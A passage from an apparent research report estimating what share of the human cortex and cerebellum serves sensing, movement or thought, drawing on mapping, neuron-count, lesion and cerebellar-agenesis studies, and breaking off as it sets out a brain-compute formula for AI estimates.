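| Visual | about 4% | 57 | 23% |
| Auditory | 1% or less | 34 | 14% |
| Touch | about 3% | 20 | 8% |
| Motor | about 3% | 6 | 2% |
| All four | about 10% | 117 | 47% |
| Everything else | about 90% | – | 53% |

The regions differ in size. Auditory areas tend to be smaller than the others, so hearing probably has less than 14 percent of the cortex and vision more than 23. Motor cortex must have more than 2 percent, because the primary motor area alone covers about 3. That area includes three of the six motor regions. If the other three are of average size, motor cortex covers about 4 percent in all.

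Motor cortex needs to be counted separately from sensory cortex because an AI that moves nothing may still have to see. Leaving out the cortex that only moves the body removes about 4 percent of the cortex. Removing close to half would mean leaving out vision and hearing as well, and much cognitive work involves reading charts, checking page layouts or listening to meetings.

The 47 percent figure could be too high or too low. It includes several regions that other researchers would call association cortex. Sereno and colleagues count two parts of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex as visual, though that area is usually associated with planning and working memory. They count part of Brodmann's area 45 as auditory, though neurologists consider it part of Broca's area, which is important for speech and language. They also count the region best known for recognising faces as visual.

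However, scans can miss small maps. In the owl monkey, electrode recordings show that some complete maps of a quarter of the visual field are narrower than the 2 to 3 millimetres a typical scan can resolve. Once researchers recorded from enough points, they found a map in nearly all of that monkey's 24 visual areas. Sereno and colleagues also tested only one dimension of each map, which for vision was the direction from the centre of gaze and not the distance from it. Some of the human cortex that now looks unmapped may hold maps that nobody has yet found the right stimulus to reveal.

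The split between touch and movement is also less certain than the split between vision and hearing. A person who moves a hand also feels it move, so the same scan picks up both motor and sensory activity. Sereno and colleagues relied on earlier anatomical work to decide which regions to call motor.

Whether an area holds a map depends on how it arranges its inputs. Sereno and colleagues complain that many researchers who scan people doing cognitive tasks assume, without good reason, that higher areas cannot contain simple maps. Artificial image-recognition networks also keep neighbouring points together through many layers of processing, and they end up with quite abstract categories. Under the map definition, "sensory" cortex may therefore include areas that do a lot of what people ordinarily call thinking.

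### How people compare with other animals

The share of cortex that serves the senses is much higher in most other mammals. Hofman describes almost the whole neocortex of the hedgehog as sensory and motor. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* (Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos, 2013) assigns 52 percent of the cortical surface in mice to the senses, including smell, and 9 percent to movement. *Why Is There So Much More Research on Vision* reports that 54 percent of the macaque neocortex takes part in vision, 11 percent serves only touch and 3 percent serves only hearing.

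These figures come from researchers who applied the labels by different rules, so differences of a few percentage points may not be meaningful. The size of the primary visual area is easier to compare because its border is unusually clear. According to measurements in *Cortical adaptation of the night monkey to a nocturnal niche environment*, this area covers 20 percent of the cortical surface in the marmoset and 12 percent in the macaque. It covers about 10 percent in the chimpanzee and less than 4 percent in people.

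A chimpanzee's hemisphere has around 350 square centimetres of cortex, and a human's has around 600 more. If the human primary areas are no larger than the chimpanzee's, practically all of the extra cortex lies outside them. Glasser and colleagues locate most of the expansion in the association areas at the side of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes. This is decent evidence that the abilities people have and chimpanzees lack depend on association cortex. It doesn't show that association cortex can produce them alone, since it evolved connected to existing sensory and motor areas.

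### From area to neurons

The number of neurons under a given area of cortex depends on how densely they are packed and how thick the sheet is:

Neurons under a square millimetre = neurons per cubic millimetre × thickness in millimetres

The mouse's primary visual cortex has about 155,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, just over twice as many as its motor cortex. But it is thinner, at 0.58 millimetres against 0.89, so it has only about a third more neurons under each square millimetre of surface (about 91,000 against 67,000).

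In primates the differences are larger. *Neuron densities vary across and within cortical areas in primates* (Collins, Airey and colleagues, 2010) counted the neurons in small pieces of cortex from one hemisphere each of two galagos (small nocturnal primates), an owl monkey, a macaque and a baboon. According to a summary by Young and colleagues, all four species showed the same pattern. Neurons were most densely packed in the primary visual cortex, and the other visual areas were also dense. The primary areas for hearing and touch were denser than their surroundings, but motor cortex was sparse.

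Young and colleagues then examined primary motor cortex in six species. In one galago, they checked the area's borders by passing small currents into the cortex and watching which part of the body moved. The galagos had an average of 69,000 neurons under a square millimetre of primary motor cortex, compared with 86,000 for the cortex as a whole and 182,000 for the primary visual area. Primary motor cortex covers 2.8 percent of their cortical surface, so it has only about 2.2 percent of the cortex's neurons. In the species for which Young and colleagues could calculate it, the area's share of the surface was between 2 and 4 percent, except in a single owl monkey, where it was 8.6 percent.

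Ribeiro and colleagues did the human count on the right hemisphere of a 65-year-old woman with no known brain disease. They set it in agar and used an industrial food slicer to cut it from front to back into 101 slices, each 2 millimetres thick. They then separated the grey matter from the white in every slice and counted the neurons in the grey matter with the isotropic fractionator. Some tissue stuck to the blade, so their total of 4.6 billion neurons is too low, but the shares are still correct if every slice lost about the same amount, as they assume.

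| Part of the cortex | Share of grey matter | Share of neurons | Neurons per milligram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal | 10.0% | 7.6% | 17,700 |
| Behind the prefrontal part, above the temporal lobe | 32.9% | 27.1% | 18,800 |
| Temporal | 14.0% | 11.8% | 18,000 |
| Insula, a fold hidden at the side of the brain | 1.4% | 1.3% | 19,900 |
| Parietal | 18.7% | 19.1% | 25,400 |
| Occipital | 22.9% | 33.3% | 39,000 |

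The occipital part has a third of the neurons but less than a quarter of the grey matter. The primary visual area, which lies within it, is even denser, with about 58,000 neurons per milligram.

The 33.3 percent is not the share of visual cortex. Ribeiro and colleagues used anatomical landmarks to define the prefrontal and temporal parts, but they drew the front border of the occipital part where the relation between volume and neuron number changed. Because they used density to define the occipital part, its high density is partly a result of where they drew the border. Many visual areas also lie further forward, in the temporal and parietal lobes. The data come from one hemisphere of one person.

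The figures still allow a rough conversion of the 47 percent into neurons, under three assumptions: all of the occipital part holds maps, the other mapped regions have the average neuron density of the cortex in front of the occipital part, and shares of surface and volume are about equal. The mapped regions would then have about 54 percent of the cortex's neurons, and association cortex 46 percent. Counting neurons instead of area changes the result by about 7 percentage points, much less than switching between the narrow and broad definitions does.

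Visual cortex is dense because its neurons are small. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* reports that in four species of New World monkey, neurons towards the front of the brain are more loosely packed and tend to have larger cell bodies. Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos suggest that this is because visual areas mostly process signals from nearby points, whereas areas at the front combine signals from all over the cortex, which takes larger neurons with more branches.

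Neurons with more branches generally have room for more synapses. If synapses are about equally dense throughout the cortex, a region's share of synapses matches its share of grey matter, so the occipital part has about 23 percent of the synapses, compared with 33 percent of the neurons. Since most compute estimates start from synapses, leaving out vision would probably save less compute than the neuron shares imply.

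### The prefrontal share

Writers who assign thought to a single region usually choose the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the frontal lobe. Brodmann put it at 29 percent of the cortical surface in humans, 17 percent in chimpanzees and 11.5 percent in rhesus monkeys. For a century, these figures have supported the idea that human intelligence comes from an unusually large prefrontal cortex.

*No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) challenges that idea. It finds that the prefrontal region has about 8 percent of the cortex's neurons in both people and other primates, with no clear difference between them. On this account, people differ from other primates in the absolute number of prefrontal neurons, which is about 1.3 billion (8 percent of the cortex's 16 billion).

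The gap between 29 percent and 8 percent comes mostly from different definitions of prefrontal cortex. Ribeiro and colleagues counted only the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres. This definition is easy to apply to a sliced brain of any species, but it leaves out much of what Brodmann included. Neuron density explains little of the gap, because the prefrontal part of the hemisphere that Ribeiro and colleagues sliced had 10 percent of the grey matter and 7.6 percent of the neurons.

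Researchers can also define the prefrontal cortex very broadly. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites a count in which the frontal lobe has 34 percent of the cortex's neurons. Of those, 85 percent are in the prefrontal cortex and 15 percent are in the primary motor cortex. By that count, the prefrontal cortex has 29 percent of all cortical neurons, or about 4.6 billion. But the prefrontal figure includes the premotor and supplementary motor areas, which prepare movements and which Sereno and colleagues map as motor.

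Researchers still dispute whether the human prefrontal cortex is larger than expected for a primate. *The prefrontal cortex*, another review, cites work by Smaers and colleagues that compared the size of the prefrontal cortex with that of the primary visual cortex and the frontal motor areas. The three increase in size together across most primates, but the prefrontal cortex is larger than this pattern predicts in great apes, and much larger in humans. This finding and the 8 percent figure can both be correct, because the two studies define the prefrontal cortex differently, and one measures surface area while the other counts neurons.

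The dispute matters less than it seems to for a machine that only thinks, because nobody has shown that cognitive work needs only the prefrontal cortex. By the map definition, the rest of the association cortex is several times as large as the narrow prefrontal region. A compute estimate based on the 8 percent alone would leave out the parietal and temporal areas that grew so much in human evolution.

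### Visual cortex in people born blind

All these shares assume that an area does what its label indicates, and the best-known reason to doubt this is the visual cortex of blind people. *Activation of the primary visual cortex by Braille reading in blind subjects* (Sadato, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 1996) reports that the primary visual area became active in brain scans when people blind from an early age read with their fingers, but not when sighted people felt for patterns with theirs.

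Activity in the visual cortex during reading by touch could be a side effect, so *Functional relevance of cross-modal plasticity in blind humans* (Cohen, Celnik and colleagues, 1997) used magnetic pulses to disrupt that area while people read. Blind readers made more mistakes, but sighted people identifying raised letters did not. *Alexia for Braille following bilateral occipital stroke in an early blind woman* (Hamilton, Keenan and colleagues, 2000) describes a woman who read Braille fluently until strokes damaged the back of her brain on both sides. Afterwards she could no longer read it, though her sense of touch was otherwise good.

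In people born blind, the visual cortex also responds to language. *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2011) found that parts of this cortex respond more to spoken sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and more to real words than to nonsense, as the usual language areas do. So cortex that analyses edges and colours in most people can apparently help work out what a sentence means.

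The visual cortex may also do non-visual work in sighted people. The magnetic pulses did not impair the sighted volunteers' touch, which supports the idea that this cortex takes on other work only when it develops without signals from the eyes. But *Spoken language comprehension activates the primary visual cortex* (Seydell-Greenwald, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the primary visual area responds to spoken sentences in sighted people too. The response was about equally strong for abstract and concrete words, so the listeners were probably not just picturing what they heard. Nobody knows whether the response contributes to understanding.

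If visual cortex can do language, the circuitry of the cortex is probably fairly general, and the labels describe which signals an area receives. That weakens the argument that sensory cortex is unsuited to thought, but it doesn't show that thought needs the extra tissue. Sighted people understand sentences while their visual cortex is processing what they see. Blind people, who have that additional cortex available, don't perform at a wholly different level on cognitive tasks, though some studies find that they have better memory for words. The sighted case is the relevant one for an AI that receives text as data, so leaving out the visual areas still seems plausible, except for whatever they contribute to imagining shapes and scenes.

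### Planning regions in the motor strip

*A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex* (Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues, 2023) revised the textbook picture of the primary motor cortex, which might seem the safest part of the cortex to call purely motor. Textbooks show it as a continuous map of the body, from the feet at the top of the head to the face at the side. The researchers scanned a few people for many hours each, which gives much sharper maps than averaging over many people, and then checked the result in large collections of ordinary scans.

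Gordon and colleagues found separate regions for the foot, the hand and the mouth, and three other regions, between and below them, that don't control any one body part. These three are active when a person plans a coordinated action or moves the trunk, and their activity at rest is closely tied to that of a network involved in setting goals, noticing errors and regulating arousal. Gordon and colleagues propose that the three regions prepare the whole body for action, for instance by adjusting posture and heart rate before a movement starts.

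Sereno and colleagues divided the same strip into face, hand and foot, with nothing in between, so maps of the motor cortex depend on what researchers ask people to do. Nearby cortex is also more mixed in function than the names of the surrounding areas suggest. Glasser and colleagues describe a small area, 55b, directly in front of the primary motor cortex and between two areas that control eye movements. It responds strongly when people listen to a story. In about one person in ten it is in an unusual place or split in two, so averaging over many people would blur it into the surrounding motor areas.

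These findings don't show that the motor strip does abstract thinking. Gordon and colleagues describe the planning of bodily actions, which includes adjustments, such as to heart rate, that a system without a body doesn't need to make. Their evidence is mainly about brain activity and connections, and it doesn't establish what a person would lose if only the regions in between were damaged. People whose damage is confined to the motor strip become weak or paralysed on one side, but they can usually still reason. The finding does show that the brain doesn't cleanly separate deciding on an action from carrying it out. But the whole strip covers only about 3 percent of the cortex, so including or excluding these regions hardly changes an estimate of how much cortex thinking needs.

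### Thinking with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, usually in children. Patients lose about half of their cortex, but many go on to attend school and hold conversations.

*The cognitive outcome of hemispherectomy in 71 children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) followed one of the largest groups of patients to have this operation. IQ changed by less than 15 points, which is one standard deviation on the usual scale, in 34 of the 53 patients tested before and after the operation. Losing half of the cortex therefore made no large difference to the measured intelligence of nearly two thirds of these patients.

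The children's IQs after surgery were compared with their IQs shortly before it, when they had a badly diseased hemisphere and frequent seizures, and many already had an intellectual disability. The hemisphere that the surgeons removed may have been contributing little, or may have been disrupting the healthy one. A stable IQ therefore shows that the patients lost little of the ability they still had. They might have thought better with two healthy hemispheres, so the result doesn't show that thinking needs at most half of the cortex.

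The effects of losing a hemisphere also depend on age. The left hemisphere handles most language in most people, but if surgeons remove it from a young child, the right one can take over. Adults who lose it usually lose most of their speech. Only the adult cases are strong evidence of what the missing hemisphere normally did, because the child's brain develops with just one.

Some patients still do very well. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports scans of six adults who had the operation as children and whose language was intact. Their remaining hemisphere had the same networks as a hemisphere in a healthy brain, but with stronger connections between them. Even a few such cases show that half the usual cortex can be enough for a normal conversation and much everyday reasoning, and this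 holds even though the missing half was diseased. They don't show that half is enough for the hardest cognitive work, because nobody has tested these patients on it.

The operation is also a poor test of whether thought can do without the sensory and motor areas in particular, because the patient keeps a full set of visual, auditory, touch, motor and association areas in the remaining hemisphere. The permanent losses are mostly sensory and motor: vision on the side opposite the removed hemisphere, and fine control of the fingers on that side. Each hemisphere maps mainly the opposite half of the body and of the visual field, so the remaining one can't fully take over these functions. Language and reasoning aren't tied to one side of the body or visual field, and a single hemisphere can apparently support much of both.

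## Whether the cerebellum takes part in thinking

A compute estimate based on neuron counts depends heavily on whether people use the cerebellum to think. Brain scans and studies of patients make it likely that much of the cerebellum plays some part in thought, but nobody knows exactly what it contributes or how much thinking depends on it.

### The traditional account

Damage to the cerebellum makes people's movements clumsy and badly timed, but doesn't paralyse them. In Michigan Public's *A Man's Incomplete Brain Reveals Cerebellum's Role In Thought And Emotion* (2015), the Harvard neurologist Jeremy Schmahmann describes the roadside test for drunk drivers as a test of the cerebellum. Alcohol impairs the cerebellum, so the driver can no longer walk a straight line or bring a finger to the nose.

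The cerebellum's wiring suits it to learning from errors. After a movement goes wrong, correction signals from the climbing fibres should make the next attempt a little better. Fiez and Stoodley describe two kinds of internal model that the cerebellum could learn this way. A forward model receives a copy of a motor command and predicts where the limb will go or what the person will feel. An inverse model works out the commands that would produce a desired path. Prediction helps because signals from the limbs take time to reach the brain, and a fast movement may be over before they arrive.

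The cerebellum's maps of the body also suit coordination. They consist of tiny patches, and patches for distant body parts often lie side by side. *The human cerebellum has almost 80% of the surface area of the neocortex* (Sereno, Diedrichsen and colleagues, 2020) suggests that parallel fibres running across several patches combine signals from many parts of the body, which would help with complex actions.

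This wiring is not specific to movement. *Cerebellar Contributions to Major Depression* notes that the cerebellar cortex looks the same throughout under a microscope, whereas the cerebral cortex has visible borders between areas. Parts of the cerebellum therefore probably differ mainly in where their signals come from and where they go. If every part does the same computation, a part connected to association cortex might refine thoughts the way another part refines movements. In *Disorders of the Cerebellum*, Schmahmann calls the result of damage to such a part "dysmetria of thought", after the medical term for misjudging the distance of a movement.

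Uniform wiring is only indirect evidence for this theory. Colton Casto, who studies language in the brain at Harvard and MIT, said in The Transmitter's article *Cerebellum responds to language like cortical areas* that similar cerebellar circuits may perform similar or different computations, depending on the information they receive.

### Connections and surface area

The cerebral cortex and the cerebellum exchange signals in loops, and each side of the cerebellum connects mainly with the opposite side of the cortex. Anatomists have traced these loops with viruses that spread from one neuron to the next. *Cerebro-cerebellar circuits in autism spectrum disorder* describes connections between part of the prefrontal cortex and two regions towards the back of the cerebellum, Crus I and Crus II. Both regions are part of lobule VII, the largest of the ten lobules in the human cerebellum.

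Sereno, Diedrichsen and colleagues measured how much the human cerebellum has expanded. Its smallest folds are a few millimetres across and tightly packed, so ordinary scans blur them together. The researchers scanned one woman's preserved cerebellum for 12 hours, at a resolution of 0.19 millimetres, and used software to unfold its surface. When they reduced the resolution to half a millimetre, the measured surface area fell by half.

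The full surface of the human cerebellum came to 1,590 square centimetres, or 78 percent of the roughly 2,038 square centimetres of neocortex in an average woman. The largest earlier estimate was 1,128 square centimetres. In a macaque, the same method gave 90 square centimetres for the cerebellum and 269 for the neocortex, a ratio of 33 percent. The human cerebellum therefore has nearly eighteen times the area of the macaque's, while the human neocortex has between seven and eight times.

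Sereno and colleagues think the extra surface probably makes room for more connections with the parietal and prefrontal cortex. They suggest that a large cerebellum may have been as important as a large neocortex for language, toolmaking and complex social life. They also speculate that parts of the cerebellum now coordinate "conceptual movements", such as rearranging a plan or an equation.

The measurements come from one person and one monkey, but ordinary variation is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The purpose of the expansion is much less certain. Lemon and Edgley (2010), in *Life without a cerebellum*, recount that the enlargement of the human cerebellum helped persuade researchers that it supports advanced movement skills, such as speech and tool use. The elephant's enormous cerebellum is another reason not to treat growth of the cerebellum as evidence that it takes part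 in thinking.

### Maps made with scanners

Functional scans provide more direct evidence. In one method, researchers scan people at rest and assign each point in the cerebellum to the network in the cerebral cortex whose activity it follows most closely. *Resting state cortico-cerebellar functional connectivity networks* notes that a point may follow several networks, but a map made with this winner-take-all rule shows only one.

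The best-known map of this kind, by Randy Buckner and colleagues, used scans of 1,000 people. According to *Cerebellar Contributions to Major Depression*, they linked about half of the cerebellar cortex to higher cognitive and emotional functions. In a 2018 study of 10 people, a Washington University team put the share higher, linking 80 percent of the cerebellum to areas involved in functions such as abstract thinking, planning, emotion, memory and language, and 20 percent to areas involved in movement (Michigan Public, 2018).

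The two results conflict less than they appear to. Even if half of the cerebellum is tied to higher functions, the other half isn't necessarily all motor, because some of it may be linked to networks for attention or the senses. Washington University's *Mind's quality control center found in long-ignored brain area* counts attention as a higher function, so the two teams may have classified the same tissue differently.

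Scans of people doing tasks show much the same layout. *A hierarchical atlas of the human cerebellum for functional precision mapping* (Nettekoven, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) combined seven large datasets. In a later talk, *A functional atlas of the cerebellum*, Nettekoven describes the front of the cerebellum as mostly motor and the back, especially Crus I and II, as active in higher cognition. *Language and the Cerebellum* (Jobson, Hoffman and colleagues, 2024) found that movement, working memory and language comprehension activated mostly separate regions, with some overlap.

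The cerebellum's functional map changes in early childhood. *Functional development of the human cerebellum from birth to age five* reports that in the first few months after birth, most of the cerebellum is functionally connected to the cortex's primary networks. The areas with these connections then shrink in the back of the cerebellum, and by age five the map looks much like an adult's. The cognitive regions seem to take on their adult connections while children are learning to talk.

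All these maps show which parts of the cortex cerebellar activity follows, but not whether the cerebellum helps them. Jörn Diedrichsen, who worked on both the surface reconstruction and the atlas, told The Transmitter that the cortex sends so many fibres to the cerebellum that a scan has trouble distinguishing incoming signals from local computation. The Transmitter also reported the Washington University team's finding that cerebellar activity lags behind cortical activity by 125 to 380 milliseconds. The lag doesn't settle the matter, because it would occur whether the cerebellum were refining thoughts from the cortex or only receiving a copy of them.

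### Language in the cerebellum

The most detailed recent work is on language. In a study published in January 2026, Casto, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues reanalysed scans of more than 800 people. According to MIT News' *A satellite language network in the brain*, they located the language areas separately in each person because areas in the cerebellum are so close together that averaging across people blurs them.

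Four regions of the cerebellum responded to language, whether people read it or heard it. One of them, in and around Crus I and II, responded only to language. It did not respond when people moved, did arithmetic, remembered locations, listened to music or watched faces, so its activity is hard to explain as preparation for speech or general mental effort. The other three regions also responded to some tasks without language, and the researchers suggest that they combine information from different parts of the cortex.

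*The cerebellar components of the human language network* reports that the region that responds only to language reacts to the meaning of whole sentences, but is less sensitive than the cortical language areas to individual words and grammar. It responded only weakly to grammatical sentences made of invented words. Fedorenko says she doesn't yet know whether the region contributes anything the cortex doesn't.

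The cerebellum may contribute to thinking by making predictions. In *Right Lateral Cerebellum Represents Linguistic Predictability* (2017), Lesage, Hansen and Miall varied how easily readers could guess the end of a written sentence, while controlling for movement and memory demands. Activity on the right side of the cerebellum varied with predictability, as one would expect if the cerebellum had a forward model of sentences as well as of limbs. *From Contrasts to Representations*, a 2026 review, describes it as an open question whether the cerebellum's role in language concerns grammar, meaning or something else.

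Wang, Tuckute and colleagues (2026), in *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical inputs*, tested whether the cerebellum merely inherits its language areas from the cortex. They studied a woman who lacks most of her left temporal lobe and a 14-year-old girl born without a left hemisphere. Both have normal language, based in the right half of the cortex. The right side of the cerebellum normally receives its language signals from the left half of the cortex, so if it inherited its language areas, it should have had none in these two people.

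The cerebellum had language areas in both cases. In the girl, the pattern of activity closely matched that of a typical cerebellum, with a correlation of 0.72. In the woman, the overall pattern was much less typical, but one region responded to sentences and not to a difficult memory task. The cerebellum's language areas therefore can't depend entirely on signals from the opposite half of the cortex, although some signals might reach them indirectly from the other half. Wang and colleagues acknowledge having no evidence that these areas help either person use language.

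### Adults who damage the cerebellum

Evidence of what the cerebellum contributes has to come from people whose cerebellum is damaged. In *The cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome*, Schmahmann and Sherman (1998) examined 20 such patients over seven years. Thirteen had had strokes, three had inflammation after an infection, three had a wasting disease of the cerebellar cortex, and one had had surgery for a tumour. Schmahmann and Sherman excluded anyone whose scans showed damage elsewhere in the brain and did not choose patients for having cognitive problems.

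In bedside examinations, 18 of the 20 patients had trouble with planning and other mental control tasks, 19 had trouble drawing or copying a diagram, and 14 struggled with mental arithmetic. Fifteen had personality changes, such as flat emotions or childish and impulsive behaviour. Damage towards the back of the cerebellum affected thought and behaviour most, while damage confined to the front had only minor effects, which matches the maps from scanners.

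The patients also took standard tests, though not all took every test. The table gives some of their average scores in standard deviations from the norm.

| Test | Patients tested | Average score relative to the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a complicated figure | 13 | −5.9 |
| Listing words that begin with a given letter | 16 | −2.7 |
| Putting pictures in order to tell a story | 14 | −1.4 |
| Overall IQ | 13 | −1.0 |
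| Arithmetic | 13 | −0.9 |
| Saying what two things have in common | 16 | −0.4 |
| Recalling a story | 14 | −0.4 |
| Vocabulary | 10 | −0.1 |

The average IQ of about 85 is well within the range found among people who live and work independently. The last three scores in the table are close enough to normal that chance could explain the difference. The patients kept their vocabulary and much of their verbal reasoning, but lost fluency and the ability to organise material in space or in sequence.

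Lemon and Edgley urge caution about such results because poor control of movement can itself lower test scores, and patients who have to correct their posture and movements consciously have less attention left for anything else. They also argue that the cerebellum can't be critical for cognition, because the deficits tend to be mild.

The first objection applies better to copying a figure, which requires a steady hand, than to the other tasks. Schmahmann and Sherman found that verbal fluency was unrelated to slurred speech, and some patients who spoke clearly did worse than others who slurred badly. The student who had the tumour removed moved almost normally but could name only seven animals in a minute. When asked how a dog and a cat are alike, she answered that a dog is brown. Steinlin and Wingeier cite another patient, born without part of the cerebellum, who had minimal motor problems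 but severe cognitive ones.

Timing is a more serious limitation. Schmahmann and Sherman examined 15 of the 20 patients within about a month of their falling ill, when anyone might perform badly, and compared them with published norms instead of with other hospital patients. They retested four patients one to nine months later and found that most scores had returned to the normal range, although mental control remained about one standard deviation below the mean. The paper also describes scans of two patients with low blood flow in parts of the cerebral cortex, so some of the symptoms may have come from cortex that had suddenly lost its usual input from the cerebellum. That would still mean the cortex normally relies on the cerebellum.

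Informal tests can miss problems that a patient notices. Eight days after a stroke, a communications director remembered words and named animals normally, but she said that financial decisions that had been second nature now took great effort, and that she could no longer keep more than one or two ideas in mind at once. She had no formal testing, so her account is the only evidence of the change.

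### People born without a cerebellum

In rare cases, a person never develops a cerebellum, a condition called cerebellar agenesis. Most people with the condition have small remnants of one, according to *Cerebellar Agenesis*, by the National Organization for Rare Disorders. In 2015, Yu, Jiang and colleagues described a woman in China with the condition in *A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis*. They could find only eight earlier reports of living patients. The woman was 24, married and had a child, according to the New Statesman.

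The most disputed case is H.C., a London man who died in 1939 at 76. Anatomists found during a dissection that he had almost no cerebellum. His brain went to Cambridge, where generations of medical students were taught that he had moved normally and had perhaps carried bricks up to roofs for a living. In 1994 the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein called this a myth, arguing that there was no evidence about the man's abilities and that every well-described case involved serious motor problems.

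Boyd (2010), in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited*, replied with records kept by his father, the anatomist who first described H.C.'s brain. H.C.'s death certificate gave his occupation as manual labourer. But a neurologist who examined him in old age described "a simple man" with slow, slurred speech, a fair memory and limited general knowledge. The hospital had admitted him with dementia, so the description is a poor guide to his earlier abilities. He could evidently hold a job, but no one measured his intelligence or coordination during his working years.

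Researchers examined another woman, H.K., much more thoroughly. They discovered the condition when she was 59, after she suddenly lost her hearing. She worked in an electronics workshop but had never learned to read or write. Her IQ, planning, memory, spatial perception and attention were all mildly to moderately impaired. She also couldn't learn to blink at a signal, a simple form of learning that depends on the cerebellum in animals. Lemon and Edgley report that the researchers couldn't rule out that her motor problems had held back her cognitive development and lowered her test scores, or estimate by how much.

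Cognitive ability varies widely in other cases. *Two Curious Cases of Complete Cerebellar Agenesis* (Leck and Pickett, 2021) describes a 55-year-old accountant who saw a doctor about back pain and a 70-year-old retired mechanic. Both had had poor balance since childhood. The letter gives no cognitive test results for either, but accountancy is cognitive work. *Clinical and MRI findings of cerebellar agenesis in two living adult patients* (2016) describes a 61-year-old man with moderate intellectual disability and a 26-year-old woman with mild intellectual disability. *Learning to live without the cerebellum* (2015) describes a 48-year-old man who had severe motor and cognitive delays in childhood and adolescence but improved over the years.

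Jonathan Keleher, whom Michigan Public interviewed when he was 33, lives on his own and has an office job. He walks a little awkwardly and can't ride a bicycle. His sister said he had to be taught things other people learn automatically, including how to speak clearly and show emotion. He gave up driving after crashing his father's car at a busy junction, where he couldn't take in everything at once. Schmahmann, who has studied him, believes that other parts of his brain have learned to do what the cerebellum normally does.

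Fiez and Stoodley conclude that every well-studied person without a cerebellum has some motor and cognitive impairment, and they call the idea that such a person can be entirely normal a "neuromyth". Steinlin and Wingeier found cognitive problems in three older cases that supporters of the idea had cited. The evidence favours their view, but it doesn't rule out that some of these people do skilled cognitive work.

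### What can be inferred from missing tissue

The accountant's case shows that a person can learn and practise a demanding office job without a cerebellum, at least if they have had a lifetime to compensate. If the rest of her brain has the usual number of neurons, she does the job with about a fifth of the normal total.

The abilities of people born without a cerebellum don't prove that it does nothing for thought in other people. If they did, they would also prove that it does nothing for movement, since these people can walk, and H.C. did manual work. Fiez and Stoodley compare them with children who lose the left hemisphere and still develop good language. Both groups show what a brain can do when it develops without a part, not how a typical brain divides the work.

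An ability that survives without a cerebellum may also be impaired. A person may reach a normal score by working harder or more slowly, or after years of extra teaching. Keleher's father said that his son's progress had taken decades. If the cerebellum mainly makes skills fast and automatic, people without one would be slower and need more effort, which a test without a time limit doesn't measure.

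The impairments are ambiguous too, because low scores in these patients can't be attributed to the missing cerebellum alone. A child who walks and talks late has fewer chances to explore and converse, and may get less schooling. The mechanic's mother took him out of school after the fifth grade. Whatever stopped the cerebellum from forming may also have harmed other parts of the brain. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* follows a girl who also has a malformed cerebral cortex. Researchers had to compare her with three-year-olds when she was five and with six-year-olds when she was eleven.

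The way doctors find these people probably also skews the published cases. Doctors find severe cases in infancy, but they find adults such as the accountant through scans done for other reasons. A person with no symptoms might never have a scan, so we can't tell from the published cases how common a good outcome is.

Lemon and Edgley note that people born without a cerebellum are much less impaired than adults whose cerebellum is suddenly damaged, which suggests that the young brain compensates well. But Wang and colleagues cite studies in which earlier damage to the cerebellum caused worse and longer-lasting language problems than later damage, the opposite of what happens with the cerebral cortex. If those findings are right, the cerebellum may matter more for learning language than for using it once learned. Fiez and Stoodley favour this idea and describe the cerebellum as a "learning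 machine" for the cortex.

### How much of the cerebellum is motor

According to the two resting maps, between a fifth and a half of the cerebellum serves movement. The upper figure is probably too high, because it assumes that everything Buckner and colleagues did not tie to cognition or emotion is motor.

Surface area gives a rough check on how much of the cerebellum follows the cortex's primary networks. By the age of five, the parts that do lie mostly in lobules I to VI and lobule VIII. Sereno and colleagues found that lobules VII and VIII together have almost twice the area of lobules I to VI, so lobules I to VI can have only about a third of the total. A third is a reasonable central estimate for the primary share, since counting the primary part of lobule VIII would raise it and leaving out the cognitive part of lobule VI would lower it. If granule cells are about equally dense throughout,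 about 46 billion of the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons would be in regions tied mainly to something other than movement.

Researchers still disagree about whether thinking needs the cerebellum. Some of its regions are labelled cognitive because they follow association cortex, but that does not establish that thinking needs them. Lemon and Edgley think the mild deficits seen after cerebellar damage count against a critical role. Fiez and Stoodley reply that the standard tests were designed mostly with the cerebral cortex in mind and are poor at detecting what the cerebellum adds. They expect people with cerebellar damage to have more trouble performing at their best and acquiring new information. Measuring how quickly these patients learn an unfamiliar cognitive skill that requires little movement would test this better than another IQ score.

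## What a compute estimate becomes when parts of the brain are left out

Leaving out the cerebellum reduces a compute estimate by about 80 percent if the estimate is proportional to the number of neurons, but by only about 6 percent if it is proportional to the number of synapses. Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate has one term of each kind, so the reduction depends on which term is larger.

### The formula and its inputs

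Carlsmith adds up the compute needed to model what brain cells do when they signal and learn:

Total FLOP/s = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signalling

Synaptic transmission is the effect a spike has when it reaches a synapse. A firing decision is the process that determines whether a neuron spikes, given its inputs. Other signalling can happen through supporting cells, slowly diffusing chemicals and direct electrical connections between neurons. Carlsmith guesses that these wouldn't add much to the compute estimate, mainly because his impression is that computational neuroscientists treat ordinary spikes, and changes in how neurons respond to them, as the main way the brain processes information. What he found about the speed, precision and frequency of the other signals seemed to him compatible with that view.

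The first two terms are:

Synaptic transmission = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per arriving spike

Firing decisions = neurons × FLOP/s per neuron

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second arriving at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| **Synaptic transmission, FLOP/s** | 10^13 | 10^17 |
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^11 |
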